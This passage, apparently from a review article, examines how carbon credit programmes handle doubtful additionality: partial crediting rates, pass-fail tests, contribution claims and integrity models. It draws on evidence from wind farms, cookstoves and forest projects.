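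But varying the share in a model does not show how to estimate it. Ruan and colleagues suggest using historical data and interviews with industry experts. They also suggest higher rates for classes in which crediting programmes have accepted more applications. This is hard to reconcile with their own simulation, in which they treat a 94% acceptance rate as evidence of leniency and assume a true share of half. One of their candidates for a high rate is cookstoves in Bangladesh, where programmes accepted 97% of applications, but Probst and colleagues found that only 11% of cookstove credits represented real reductions. Acceptance can also depend on who judges the application, as with biomass projects in Brazil, where the rate was 26% under the CDM and 90% in the voluntary market.

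The assumption about lying matters almost as much. Half credits add about 1.4 percentage points to a farm's return. If the average true return is 8%, most of the additional farms are only slightly below the hurdle, and 1.4 points is enough to get them built. But if the developers were honest and the average return was 6.2%, half credits would lift it only to about 7.6%, and more than half of the farms would probably not go ahead. In that case nearly all the farms built with full credits would be additional, and the right rate would be close to 1. The reported returns would be the same either way, so a regulator who wrongly suspected honest developers of lying could stop most of their projects.

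The classes also have to be fairly uniform. True returns in the artificial pool have a standard deviation of 0.57 points, and when Ruan and colleagues raised it to 1.5, partial crediting did worse than pass-fail testing. Chinese wind farms are an unusually easy case because the 1,614 projects used only two hurdle rates, while 1,107 Indian wind projects used 335. A regulator could split Indian wind power into narrower classes, but each class would contain fewer projects from which to estimate a share, and developers would have more boundaries to dispute.

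Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that real developers don't all understate their returns by the same amount, and that their data include only projects that applied for credits. The second limitation seems more serious for a scheme that doesn't test each project. Some developers of profitable wind farms presumably never applied because they expected to fail or did not want the expense. If half credits became automatic, these developers would have good reason to apply, and the share of projects that are additional would fall below the share estimated from past applications.

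### When the fraction belongs to a single project

In the simulation, a rate of 0.5 means that half the farms are additional. Each farm is either wholly additional or not additional at all, and the regulator cannot tell which. Newlin and Moffa use a fraction in a different sense. They argue that one project can be partly additional if it earns money from other sources, as a power station does when it sells electricity. Their formula compares the return that investors require with the return that the project would earn without credits:

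crediting rate = (required return − return without credits) ÷ required return

They call the result a discount rate, although it is the share of credits that the project keeps.

Their example is Nam Hinboun, a 15-megawatt hydropower project in Laos that began operating in 2022. Its documents list a required return of 14.68% and a return from selling electricity of 9.92%. The required return is high because lenders consider Laos risky. The gap was large enough to pass the additionality test, so the project qualified for credits for all 44,615 tonnes of its estimated annual reductions. Under the formula, the crediting rate is 0.324, and the project would receive 14,455 credits a year. Newlin and Moffa reason that electricity sales already provide two-thirds of the required return, so two-thirds of the project did not need the incentive.

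This fraction describes where the project's money comes from, not what the credits caused. A dam can't be partly built, so if the credits decided whether Nam Hinboun went ahead, all 44,615 tonnes are additional, and if they did not, none are. Newlin and Moffa concede that some projects are all or nothing, but they still call a project that gets 50% of its revenue from credits "more additional" than one that gets 10%. The first project does depend more on credits, and that might make it more likely to be additional. But the formula does not estimate that probability, and it could give a low rate to a project that would certainly have failed without its credits.

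Some projects are partly additional. If the owner of the brickworks would have replaced one of three old kilns anyway, but replaces all three because of the credits, two-thirds of the reduction is additional. If the owner would otherwise have replaced a single kiln five years later, only the first five years of savings are additional. These fractions describe how much the payment changed what one owner did, and a correct baseline would already include them. A class-wide share cannot substitute for them, because it would give the same award to an owner who would have replaced all three kilns anyway.

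One objection is that a project may need all its credits to be viable. Newlin and Moffa see some merit in this but expect it to apply to fewer projects than critics might think. Politics and environmental conditions also influence what gets built, a smaller supply of credits should raise their price, and buyers might pay more for credits they trust. If a project still fails, buyers can spend the money on another project or on cutting their own emissions. As renewable energy becomes more profitable, a project just short of the required return could still get a few credits where a strict pass-fail test might give it none.

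The argument about redirected demand is the most persuasive, at least if the next project in line is genuine. The argument about prices requires a large increase, since the price per credit would have to roughly triple for Nam Hinboun to earn as much from 14,455 credits as from 44,615. Newlin and Moffa note that credits for removing carbon sell for nearly four times as much as renewable energy credits, but they leave a full economic analysis of the price effect to others.

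Their own figures also give reason to doubt the example. They put the revenue the dam needs at $5.61 million a year and its revenue without credits at $4.04 million, a shortfall of $1.57 million. To close that gap, each credit would have to sell for about $35 if the dam received all 44,615 credits, or about $109 if it received 14,455. They cite a minimum fair price of €8.10 for renewable energy credits from Gold Standard, a certification body. At that price, the full allotment would cover only about a quarter of the shortfall. The owners may have expected much higher prices. If the owners did not, either the return figures in the documents are misleading or the dam went ahead for reasons other than the credits, and then even 14,455 credits a year would be too many.

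Newlin and Moffa briefly consider another rule, under which a project could generate credits only until their value at the market price brought it to its required return. They find this heavy-handed and point out that prices fluctuate. But the rule is closer to their purpose than their main formula because, unlike that formula, it would match the award to the amount of money the project lacks.

Both rules depend on what the developer reports about its finances. Under the main formula, if Nam Hinboun's owners had reported a return of 8% instead of 9.92%, the crediting rate would have risen from 0.324 to 0.455 and the award from 14,455 credits to about 20,300. The formula removes the sharp cut-off at the hurdle, but a developer can still gain more credits the further it understates its return. A fixed rate for the whole class avoids this, although developers as a group would still gain by persuading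 the regulator that most of them need the money.

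## The case against turning doubt into a fraction

A class-wide rate gives every owner of a new kiln the same partial award, although some needed the credits and others did not. Some critics would rather keep the pass-fail test and make it stricter. Others would keep paying for doubtful projects but not let anyone use them to offset emissions.

### One reduction, one cause

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the brickworks needed credits to replace its kiln. That figure describes the reviewer's knowledge. The owner would either have bought the kiln anyway or not, so the true reduction is zero or 100 tonnes, and an award of 60 credits is wrong in both cases. According to the Offset Guide's *What Makes a Higher-Quality Carbon Credit?*, crediting programmes have to make a binary decision about additionality, even though the judgement is inherently a prediction.

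This argument applies to a single reduction, not to a whole project. A project that replaces three kilns can be partly additional, but the saving at each kiln is either additional or not.

The argument is weaker if the owner hadn't decided. Credits might have raised the chance of a new kiln from 40% to 100%, with no fact about what the owner would otherwise have done. In that case, 60 tonnes seems a fair description of what the credits achieved. But a reviewer cannot easily tell whether an owner had already decided, and many owners have.

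Supporters of the pass-fail test object on practical grounds that a discount still pays projects that changed nothing. In the earlier example of 100 brickworks, 2,400 of the 6,000 credits go to owners who would have bought their kilns anyway. If the programme refused those owners, buyers could spend the money on something less doubtful, such as capturing methane where no law requires it.

### The dispute over Indigenous stewardship

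In 2026 Peter Macreadie and colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* that additionality rules could penalize Indigenous people who have looked after their land. In RMIT University's summary, *Australia's carbon markets risk penalising Indigenous stewardship*, traditional owners often cannot earn credits because their land is still intact, while landholders whose predecessors degraded an ecosystem can earn them by restoring it.

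In *Carbon markets rule change would harm mitigation and Indigenous peoples*, Williamson, Michaelowa and Johannessen (2026) accept that this can happen but do not want carbon markets to correct it. Buyers use credits to balance new emissions, but a forest or wetland that would have kept absorbing carbon anyway does not balance them. If programmes credit that absorption, net emissions rise, and the resulting climate change puts Indigenous peoples particularly at risk.

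The letter's reasoning also applies to discounts, though the letter does not discuss them. If a mangrove forest would have survived anyway, a buyer who uses even 20 credits from it instead of making cuts at home adds 20 tonnes to the atmosphere.

However, Williamson and colleagues recognize that stewardship might not continue indefinitely without specific support. If one wetland in five would disappear without payment, crediting a fifth of the carbon at risk in all five would be right on average. So the disagreement is partly about whether anyone can estimate that share, and who bears the consequences if the estimate is wrong. They would support stewardship through government programmes, philanthropy, bonds or insurance products, where a bad estimate would waste money but wouldn't let a buyer emit more.

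Kannegieter and Medlock (2026) object in *Additionality constrains investment in carbon sequestration* that the rule discourages large investments in storing carbon on land, because it excludes much of the carbon the land could store. They examine an alternative that rewards carbon as it accumulates in cropland soil. This alternative might well attract more investment, but it doesn't answer the letter's point about buyers who use the carbon to balance new emissions.

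### Approving or refusing whole methods

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) is a non-profit that decides which credits may carry its quality label. It approves or refuses crediting methods, the rulebooks that projects of one type follow. In 2024 it refused eight methods for renewable energy because it judged that they did not test rigorously enough whether projects would have gone ahead without credits (ICVCM, *Carbon credits from current renewable energy methodologies will not receive high-integrity CCP®*). The decision covered about 236 million unused credits, or 32% of the voluntary market.

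Verra responded by revising the tools that the council had found deficient. The council approved a new Verra method for renewable electricity in May 2026, but no credits issued before then qualify. The main condition, according to ICVCM's *Integrity Council announces new batch of assessment decisions*, is a financial analysis showing that credit revenue decisively improves a project's returns and raises them to the level that makes the project viable.

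A project with the same figures as Nam Hinboun, the dam in Laos, would fail this test at the minimum price Newlin and Moffa cite, because its credits would close too little of its revenue gap to determine whether it went ahead.

Refusing the old credits seems to have led to a better rule in under two years. Discounting them by 50% would have given Verra less reason to rewrite its tools, since projects could have kept selling credits under the old versions.

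There is less evidence that a refusal moves money to better projects. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, a review of research on credit quality by Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025), describes an earlier attempt. In 2019 Verra and Gold Standard stopped accepting new grid-connected renewable projects in richer countries. By 2024 companies were using substantially more renewable energy credits than before, because older projects kept issuing them and other certifiers accepted projects that the two had turned away. ICVCM has since made one of those certifiers, the Global Carbon Council in Qatar, eligible for the label, but only for projects that follow its newer, stricter rules.

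By May 2026, ICVCM had approved 40 methods and found that 25 fell short of its standard. Verra (2026) announced two more approvals in August, for rice farming and landfill gas. The approved methods covered about 107 million credits as of May, fewer than the number of approvals suggests. Most approvals went to new versions of methods that had issued very few credits, which ICVCM takes as a sign that its standard is strict.

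A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't settle how strict the standard should be. Two members of the council's expert panel, one a former co-chair, resigned in November 2024 over its approval of forestry methods. Romm and colleagues report that the two thought those methods did too little to address over-crediting, non-additionality and carbon that might not stay stored.

### What a threshold costs

Refusing a whole method also excludes sound projects that use it. The eight refused methods included one for bringing renewable electricity to rural communities, and ICVCM acknowledged that many of the least developed countries still struggle to finance clean energy. Eco-Business' *No high integrity label for carbon credits based on current renewable energy* reports that certifiers cautioned against judging whole methods.

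Ramesh (2024), writing for the ratings firm BeZero, reports that 90% of the 123 renewable projects the firm had rated faced a significant risk of being non-additional. The council's decision shut 105 of the 123 out of the label, possibly including some of the dozen or so without that risk. BeZero sells ratings of individual projects, so it has a commercial interest in showing that projects under one method differ. But its figures suggest that the council was right about most of the projects it excluded.

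Thresholds also affect what developers build. Projects using one of the landfill gas methods that ICVCM approved in 2024 qualify for the label only if they generate no electricity or have a capacity of at most 10 megawatts. A developer who planned an 11-megawatt generator would have reason to install a smaller one and burn off the remaining gas, which wastes energy.

Anyone can check the size of a generator, but an expected return is easier to misstate slightly, and the new renewable energy test relies on two of them. Suppose the required return is 8%. A wind farm that would earn 6.5% without credits and 8.2% with them passes, while one that would earn only 7.8% with them fails. The second developer could pass by assuming a slightly higher credit price. A developer whose farm is profitable without credits still has the older incentive to understate what the electricity will earn. In both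 cases, the outcome depends on how closely auditors examine the assumptions. Similarly, pass-fail testing in the wind farm simulation did well only with an accurate regulator.

Instead of a single cutoff at 8%, a programme could phase credits in, from none for a project with an expected return of 8.5% without credits to the full award for one at 7.5%. Understating the return by 0.2 points would then gain a developer 20 credits out of 100, whereas under the single cutoff it could gain all 100. But every developer with a return between 7.5% and 8.5% would now benefit from understating it, not just those close to 8%. The programme would also be issuing partial credits again, which supporters of the pass-fail test set out to avoid.

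### Paying without offsetting

A company can also pay for a project and make only a contribution claim, which says that its money supported climate action, not that it cancelled a stated quantity of emissions. Anderegg, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) recommend this for forest projects in *Towards more effective nature-based climate solutions in global forests*. They doubt that anyone can measure the projects' benefits precisely, and they do not accept that carbon held temporarily in trees makes up for fossil fuel emissions.

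A company that pays $1,000 towards a kiln the owner would have bought anyway has wasted the money. But it has not added to emissions if it makes only a contribution claim and still cuts its own emissions as planned.

The climate benefit of switching from offsetting to contribution claims depends on whether companies buy credits instead of cutting their own emissions. Some industry reports find that companies that buy many offsets reduce their emissions faster than others. Romm and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the purchases caused the reductions, and they cite an analysis of 89 companies that found no significant difference in ambition between those that offset and those that did not. If a company would have emitted the same amount either way, switching to a contribution claim makes its advertising more honest but does little for the atmosphere.

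Without a tonnage to match, a company needs some other way to decide how much to give, and Anderegg and colleagues describe two. It can charge itself a fee on each tonne it emits, ideally equal to the damage the tonne does, which most estimates put at $100 to more than $283. Or it can give a share of its profits or revenue. They cite an estimate that 141 highly profitable companies could raise $27 billion a year by paying $100 a tonne.

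The difficulty is that offsetting has been much cheaper than paying a fee on emissions. Credits from tropical forest projects sold for about $2 a tonne or less in 2024, so a company that emits a million tonnes could buy enough to claim carbon neutrality for about $2 million. A fee of $100 a tonne would cost the same company $100 million, and it could not call itself carbon neutral afterwards.

Anderegg and colleagues reply that companies also buy credits for other reasons. In one study, about 31% named competitiveness and 32% named corporate values, but these shares are too low to be strong evidence that most would keep paying. The law may matter more, since the European Union has prohibited conventional offsetting claims for consumer products and companies elsewhere face lawsuits over them. Romm and colleagues leave open whether funders will see enough value in contributions. They suggest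 a certificate for companies that pay the full social cost of their emissions, with a label such as "climate accountable".

### The funder still needs an estimate

A contribution claim keeps the claimed reduction out of the company's emissions accounts, but a funder that wants to achieve the most with its money still has to choose among projects. Suppose a landfill project costs $20 per claimed tonne and is 80% likely to be additional, while a forest project costs $5 and is 10% likely. The expected cost of a real tonne is $25 at the landfill and $50 in the forest. To calculate this, the funder divides each price by the probability that the project is additional, the same kind of fraction a regulator would use to set a crediting rate.

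A funder can use a much rougher estimate than a regulator can, because a funder needs only to rank projects correctly, and an error that affects them all equally doesn't change the ranking. If both probabilities are twice as high as they should be, a real tonne costs $50 at the landfill and $100 in the forest, and the landfill is still the better choice. A regulator who made the same mistake would issue twice as many credits as there were real reductions.

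But no one requires funders to do this calculation. Anderegg and colleagues concede that companies might favour projects with a good story but little climate benefit. They consider this arguably better than offsetting with ineffective credits, and expect journalists, researchers and ratings firms to expose some of the waste.

The question of additionality also arises in development finance, where nobody is offsetting emissions. The Center for Global Development cites an internal evaluation which estimated that the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, was essential to only 27% of its projects between 1996 and 2007. The development banks' shared definition of additionality has become broader, and a bank can now meet it by improving a project's design or its environmental standards. Those may be good reasons to invest, but a looser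 definition makes it harder to find out whether the money changed what happened.

Another option is to pay for outcomes across a whole country. A June 2026 policy paper from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK 2026) describes funds that would pay governments under rules announced in advance, without judging the additionality of individual activities. This avoids thousands of disputes about particular projects, but a generous rule would still pay governments for changes that would have happened anyway.

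### A test first, then a discount

Contributions are fairly compatible with strict tests. Romm and colleagues would allow offsets only from project types that are highly likely to be additional, and use contributions to fund worthwhile projects of other types. They place most forest, renewable energy and soil carbon projects in the second group. Landfill gas and some rigorous cookstove projects could qualify as offsets, but they would also need conservative accounting because even these have regularly received too many credits.

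The offset part of their plan therefore combines a test with a discount on whatever passes. Michaelowa also combines the two. He wants strict tests of additionality, but for baselines he supports conservative default values, partly because complicated methods exclude smallholders and Indigenous peoples. He warns that programmes must check the defaults carefully, and gives as a bad example the default that cookstove projects use for the share of firewood that does not grow back.

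Anderegg and colleagues propose a similar sequence for a physical effect that crediting methods have ignored. Trees are usually darker than the snow or grass they replace, so they absorb more sunlight and warm the climate. Programmes would exclude places where this warming outweighs the carbon stored, and could reduce credits elsewhere in proportion. If a forest stores 100 tonnes and the warming cancels 30, it would receive 70 credits. Credits would not drop suddenly at the point of exclusion, because they would already have shrunk to zero. The all-or-nothing argument does not apply either, because the 30 tonnes are an estimate of warming that occurs in that forest.

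It is harder to defend a discount for doubt about additionality that remains after the test. Suppose a test passes 48 of the 60 brickworks that needed credits and 10 of the 40 that did not. Of the 58 that pass, 83% are additional, so the programme could apply a crediting rate of about 0.83.

| Design | Credits issued | Real reductions (tonnes) | Credits to kilns that needed none |
|---|---|---|---|
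| Accept everyone | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Rate of 0.6 for everyone | 6,000 | 6,000 | 2,400 |
| Test only | 5,800 | 4,800 | 1,000 |
| Test, then a rate of 0.83 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 830 |

These figures assume that every kiln that needs credits still goes ahead on a partial award. The mixed design makes that more plausible than a flat rate does, because each owner who passes the test receives 83 credits instead of 60. It also answers much of the objection about paying for nothing, since the share of credits going to kilns that needed none falls from 40% to 17%. That fall is due entirely to the test, and the discount then brings total credits into line with the real reductions.

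The mixed design does not help the twelve owners who needed credits and failed the test, although a funder could support them with contributions. Passing rather than failing the test also still makes a large difference, now 83 credits. Each award is still wrong for the kiln that receives it, so a company that buys from only one brickworks has little protection.

The correct rate also depends on how often the test makes mistakes, which is about as hard to find out as the share of additional projects in a whole class. If the test passed 30 of the 40 owners who needed no credits, the correct rate would be 0.62. A programme that kept the rate at 0.83 would issue almost 6,500 credits for 4,800 tonnes. This is a particular danger if officials treat the discount as a reason to relax the test.

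The programme also has to run its financial test on the discounted award. In the earlier example, credits lifted a wind farm's return from 6.5% to 8.2%, just above the required 8%. At a rate of 0.83 they would lift it only to about 7.9%. The farm would pass a test based on full credits and then fail to attract investors.

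## Whether the discount numbers are arbitrary

A crediting rate of 0.83 for the brickworks that pass a test is only as reliable as the evidence that 83% of them needed the credits. Critics often call such figures arbitrary, which can mean that somebody chose the number by bargaining or rounding, that nobody could know the right number, or that a single number treats very different projects alike. Evidence that answers one of these complaints may not answer the others.

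### Bargained, unknowable or too coarse

Some discount numbers came out of bargaining. Representatives Waxman and Markey dropped the 1.25 ratio for domestic offsets without any new evidence that offsets were better than the draft assumed. Cookstove projects have a round 5% deduction for leakage, the emissions that a project shifts elsewhere. *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) compared five crediting methods, four of which let developers take the 5% deduction, run a survey, or ignore leakage if it seems very low. Developers have an incentive to choose whichever option loses them the fewest credits.

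How round a discount number is doesn't show whether it is arbitrary. The crediting rate for the Nam Hinboun dam, 0.324, has three decimal places, but it doesn't estimate how likely it is that the dam was built because of the credits. It matters more whether anyone can name evidence that would change the number.

The Grantham Research Institute's *Living with uncertainty in carbon markets* (2023) makes a deeper objection. It distinguishes credits that are merely risky from credits whose chance of success nobody can measure. Nobody can calculate the odds that a forest would have survived anyway, as a gambler can for rolling a six. The paper therefore proposes matching each credit's use to its certainty. Only credits with highly certain effects should offset emissions that the buyer could certainly have avoided, for example by taking a train instead of a plane. Less certain credits could support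 contribution claims.

To stimulate debate, the researchers also suggest in the commentary dividing the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide by the price of a credit. If the damage is $50 and a credit costs $5, the buyer retires 10 credits for each tonne it emits. This ratio doesn't depend on the odds that the credits are real. If economists raised their estimate of the damage to $100, the buyer would need 20 credits, although nothing about the projects had changed.

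The complaint that a single rate is too coarse would apply even if everyone knew the average exactly, because a rate that is correct on average for 100 brickworks can be wrong for every one of them.

### Full acceptance is a discount of zero

Defenders of discounts can reply that every programme chooses a discount, since accepting a claim in full means a discount of 0% and rejecting it means a discount of 100%. Critics who want a justification for 40% should therefore also be able to justify 0%.

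Not knowing the right discount is a poor reason to accept claims in full. Suppose a reviewer knows only that between 10 and 60 of every 100 credits in a class are real. Accepting all 100 over-credits the class by 40 to 90. Awarding 35 is wrong by at most 25 in either direction, and a reviewer who worries more about over-crediting could choose a number closer to 10. The reviewer can't show that 35 is better than 30, but can show that either is better than 100.

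This reply is weaker against someone who wants to reject doubtful claims. A programme that awards zero cannot overstate a reduction, even if it doesn't know the odds. Some sound projects would lose their funding, but contributions could pay for some of those. The Grantham Research Institute commentary takes roughly this position, since it keeps very uncertain credits out of emissions accounts without first estimating how uncertain they are.

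A pass-fail test discounts some projects by 0% and others by 100%, based on evidence about each, so the reply is also wrong to describe it as one discount for everybody. If the test sorts projects well, those two discounts fit them better than any number in between.

The reply also doesn't help anyone choose a discount between 0% and 100%. If only a tenth of a claim is real, a 5% discount leaves almost as large an error as no discount.

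### What the right rates would have been

Probst and colleagues calculate an offset achievement ratio, which is the reduction a project achieved divided by the credits it received. It therefore equals the crediting rate that would have made the total correct. They searched about 65,000 records and kept only studies with a credible comparison, such as similar land outside the project, the same factory before it could earn credits, or values from published research. They weighted each project by its credits. Besides the figures for wind, stoves and HFC-23, they report ratios of 25% for projects that protect forests from clearing, 16% for projects that destroy SF6 (another industrial greenhouse gas), and zero for American projects that change how owners manage their forests.

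The zeros are partly a convention. The underlying studies of Chinese wind power and American forest management found no statistically significant effect, and Probst and colleagues recorded that as 0%. But a study can miss a small effect. The wind study found no significant evidence that farms with credits were less profitable than farms without them. This casts serious doubt on whether the credits were needed, but it doesn't show that every farm would have gone ahead without them.

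In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) put a limit on the number for Indian wind farms without estimating any farm's profit. They collected data on 1,346 wind farms, 476 of which had registered for credits under the CDM. They looked for pairs from the same state and year in which the farm with credits was larger, on a windier site and closer to a grid connection than the farm without. In 2011, for example, a developer built a 91.8-megawatt farm with credits at Jangi in Gujarat. Ten miles away, another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits, on a less windy site three miles farther from the nearest substation. If the worse farm was worth building without credits, the better one presumably was too.

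Calel and colleagues found at least one such comparison for 257 of the 476 farms, and those 257 farms held 52% of the approved credits. The method misses any farm that would have gone ahead anyway but has no worse counterpart, so the true share is at least 52%. The crediting rate should therefore have been at most 0.48, unless the other farms cut more than one tonne per credit. The share of one half in the simulation of Chinese wind farms is slightly above 0.48.

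Calel and colleagues repeated the comparison within villages, turbine manufacturers and types of developer, in case the owners of the smaller farms had cheaper loans or some other reason to build. They conclude that a hidden factor could overturn the result only if it were almost perfectly correlated with both whether a farm needed credits and the CDM's decisions. They also found that a lottery would have given fewer credits to these farms than the CDM did. So this pass-fail test did not sort projects well, and its two numbers are no better justified than a discount would be.

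The evidence on cookstoves is mostly about quantity. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues recalculated the reductions of 51 projects in 25 countries, replacing the developers' figures with values from independent research where they had reason to expect bias. The developers' surveys reported that 86% of the stoves were in use and that households cooked 98% of their meals on them. Independent studies of similar projects found 58% and 52%. Households tend to tell surveyors what they think the surveyors want to hear, and the developers hire the surveyors. The developers also assumed, on average, that three times as much of the firewood came from forests that were not growing back as independent research indicated.

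Altogether the projects had received 26.7 million credits for about 2.9 million tonnes of reductions, or 9.2 times as many credits as they should have (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 11.5). Gill-Wiehl and colleagues did not test additionality, so the true excess could be larger. Roth, Masera and two other stove-sector specialists accept in *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting* (2024) that many projects receive too many credits.

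*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 early forest projects. They compared forest inside the projects with similar forest elsewhere over the same years. Of the 44 projects, 36 slowed deforestation, but together the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the comparisons support, which implies a crediting rate of about 0.09. The confidence interval for that ratio runs from 5.4 to 26.5, so any crediting rate between 0.04 and 0.19 would fit the data.

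Some people in the industry had argued that such studies rely on public forest maps that miss clearing visible on the projects' own maps. Swinfield and colleagues compared the two inside the project areas and found that, if anything, the public map showed more clearing. The typical deforestation rate was 0.26% a year on the public map and 0.17% in the projects' documents.

The table converts these results into discounts. Each is the discount that would have made total credits match total reductions.

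| Project type | Source | Crediting rate | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | Probst and colleagues | 0.68 | 32% |
| Indian wind farms | Calel and colleagues | at most 0.48 | at least 52% |
| Forest protection | Probst and colleagues | 0.25 | 75% |
| SF6 destruction | Probst and colleagues | 0.16 | 84% |
| Cookstoves | Gill-Wiehl and colleagues | 0.11 | 89% |
| Forest protection | Swinfield and colleagues | 0.09 | 91% |

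The rows are not fully independent. Probst and colleagues took nearly all their cookstove evidence from Gill-Wiehl and colleagues, and their forest evidence overlaps with that of Swinfield and colleagues. Several researchers also worked on more than one of the papers.

Even so, the discounts are much larger than the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's 8 to 15% or the 20% in the Waxman-Markey draft. The comparison is slightly unfair because uncertainty deductions are not meant to correct a bad baseline. But Probst and colleagues divide by the credits that projects actually received, so their figures show how much over-crediting remained after any deductions. The usual discounts are therefore worse than arbitrary, because they are consistently too small, while some discounts picked at random would have been too large.

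These studies also partly answer the objection that nobody can measure the odds. Researchers can't observe what would have happened to a forest without its project, but they have tested their comparison methods on simulated landscapes with known deforestation rates. Swinfield and colleagues report that the methods were reliable. The Grantham commentary itself says that comparisons with similar projects should make some credits easier to judge over time. The studies give a range instead of an exact rate, but for the early forest projects that range excludes every discount below about 80%.

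### How much one average hides

The cookstove average covers methods of very different quality. The table shows what would happen to a claim of 100 credits if a programme applied a rate of 0.11 to every project.

| Method and stove | Times over-credited (95% interval) | Real tonnes per 100 credits | Credits at a rate of 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered, pellet stoves | 1.5 (0.6–2.4) | 67 | 11 |
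| Surveys, ethanol stoves | 5.4 (3.2–7.6) | 19 | 11 |
| Kitchen tests, charcoal stoves | 8.6 (4.5–12.8) | 12 | 11 |
| Surveys, firewood stoves | 23.5 (0–49.3) | 4 | 11 |

The rate is about right for the charcoal stoves, but it would give the metered projects only a sixth of the credits they earned and would still give the firewood projects more than twice what they earned. A developer who paid for meters would do no better than one who asked households whether they had used the stove in the past week or month.

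Setting a separate rate for each row would remove most of the unfairness between methods, but each rate would depend on fewer projects. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues had only three metered projects, and the interval for those includes 1, so they may not be over-credited at all. The interval for the 13 firewood projects is so wide that it hardly limits the rate. Narrower classes therefore weaken the complaint about coarseness but strengthen the one about ignorance.

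Forest projects vary at least as much. A few of the largest issuers account for most of the excess credits. Swinfield and colleagues find that over-crediting falls from 10.7 times to about 4.0 without the nine largest. Applying a rate of 0.09 to every project would give the rest little more than a third of the credits they had earned, while the nine would still receive too many. Three projects had claimed less than they achieved, so any discount would widen that gap. Eight had lost more forest than their comparison areas, although the difference was statistically significant for only one, and any rate above zero would still give them credits.

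Researchers can't yet measure single forest projects well enough to give each one its own rate. Probst and colleagues compared estimates by West and colleagues with those by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues. Across all the projects that each team studied, one found that 8.2% of the credits were real and the other found 42%. Much of that gap comes from the choice of projects, since the figures were 10.5% and 18.5% for the 26 projects that both teams studied. The two teams therefore agree fairly well on the group, and either figure would justify a discount of more than 80%. But they agree much less about which projects did well. The correlation between their estimates for individual projects is only 0.4, so a developer who received a rate of 0.1 could often find a respectable method that would have produced a higher one.

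### Multiplying four estimates

Most of these studies examine one or two sources of error. Haase, Lauer and Schneider (2025), in *The Carbon Credit Environmental Integrity (CENVI) Model*, try to combine all the main ones. Their model, from the Oeko-Institut, sorts credits into categories by type of project, crediting programme and calculation method. For each category it estimates four shares:

- credits that match real reductions, if the project is additional (quantification)
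- credits from additional projects (additionality)
- credits whose carbon stays out of the atmosphere for at least 100 years, or whose loss somebody makes good (permanence)
- credits that no other project has also claimed (double issuance)

The model multiplies the four shares to get a "total integrity factor", which is in effect a crediting rate. Haase and colleagues give the example of 100 credits from wind farms. Permanence and double issuance are not problems here, so those shares are 100%. The calculation method exaggerates reductions slightly, so only 80 credits match real ones. Only 20 of the 100 come from farms that needed the credits. The total integrity factor is therefore 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%.

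Haase and colleagues take some inputs from published studies and use their own judgement where there are none. They aim for the best estimate rather than a cautious one. They also convert verbal scores into round numbers. For example, if another assessment describes a method as likely to exaggerate by 10 to 30%, they assume 120 credits for every 100 real tonnes, so 83% of the credits are real. When two projects claim the same reduction, they assign half of it to each. Critics can object to the round figures, but the assumptions are published, so a critic can replace the 83% with another number and see what changes.

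Haase and colleagues also avoid false precision by publishing only one of four grades for each category, not its total. The worst grade covers every total below 33%. Of the expected annual reductions in the categories they assessed, 89% received that grade and none received the best. The 89% may be somewhat too high for the market as a whole, because when they lack some of a category's shares, they assign the worst grade if any known share is below 33% and otherwise leave the category out.

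Multiplication also assumes that the shares are independent. Haase and colleagues defend this by arguing that each share concerns a separate aspect of quality. For example, a wind farm's finances determine whether it needs credits, while the calculation method determines whether the credits match its output. But they also point out that a project with exaggerated reductions receives more credits, so credit revenue is more likely to make it viable. If so, projects that needed their credits will tend to be the ones with exaggerated claims.

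The wind example shows how much this could matter. Suppose ten farms receive ten credits each, but only two of the farms needed them, and 80 of the 100 credits match real reductions. The result depends on how many of the 20 exaggerated credits went to the two farms that needed them.

| Where the 20 exaggerated credits are | Real credits at the two additional farms | Share that is both real and additional |
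|---|---|---|
| All at the other eight farms | 20 of 20 | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 16 of 20 | 16% |
| Half at the two additional farms | 10 of 20 | 10% |
| All at the two additional farms | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The same results follow from the formula 16% × (1 + r), which gives the combined share when r is the correlation between a credit being real and being additional. In this example, r can range from −1 to 0.25. The link between exaggeration and viability makes r negative, so the true share would be below 16%. But r could also be positive, for instance if careless developers get both measurements and finances wrong.

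The correlation hardly affects the grade for this category, because every figure in the table is below 33% and gets the worst grade. It matters more for better projects. If 60% of credits were real and 50% were additional, multiplying would give 30%, but the share that was both real and additional could be anything from 10% to 50%. Two categories with identical inputs could therefore need very different discounts.

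The cookstove study shows a sign of this problem. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues corrected eight sources of error one at a time. Correcting only the share of non-renewable firewood, for example, showed that the projects were over-credited 1.7 times, and correcting only the number of stoves in use gave 1.4. Multiplying all eight results gives about 4.6, but correcting all eight errors together gave 9.2, a gap too large to be due to rounding. This may be partly because some of the errors occur in the same projects, and partly because the saving is the difference between fuel use before and after the new stove, so errors in the two figures don't simply multiply. Someone with only the separate averages would have set the crediting rate at 0.22 when 0.11 was correct.

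### Which complaints hold for which projects

For cookstoves, the right number can largely be worked out, because a meter or a fuel receipt records what a household burns. The serious complaint is that the discount is too coarse, and setting a separate rate for each method would largely address it. But a programme that required meters would need only a small discount, and perhaps none for quantity. A discount of 89% is reasonable for credits that already exist, but much less so as a permanent substitute for measuring the fuel.

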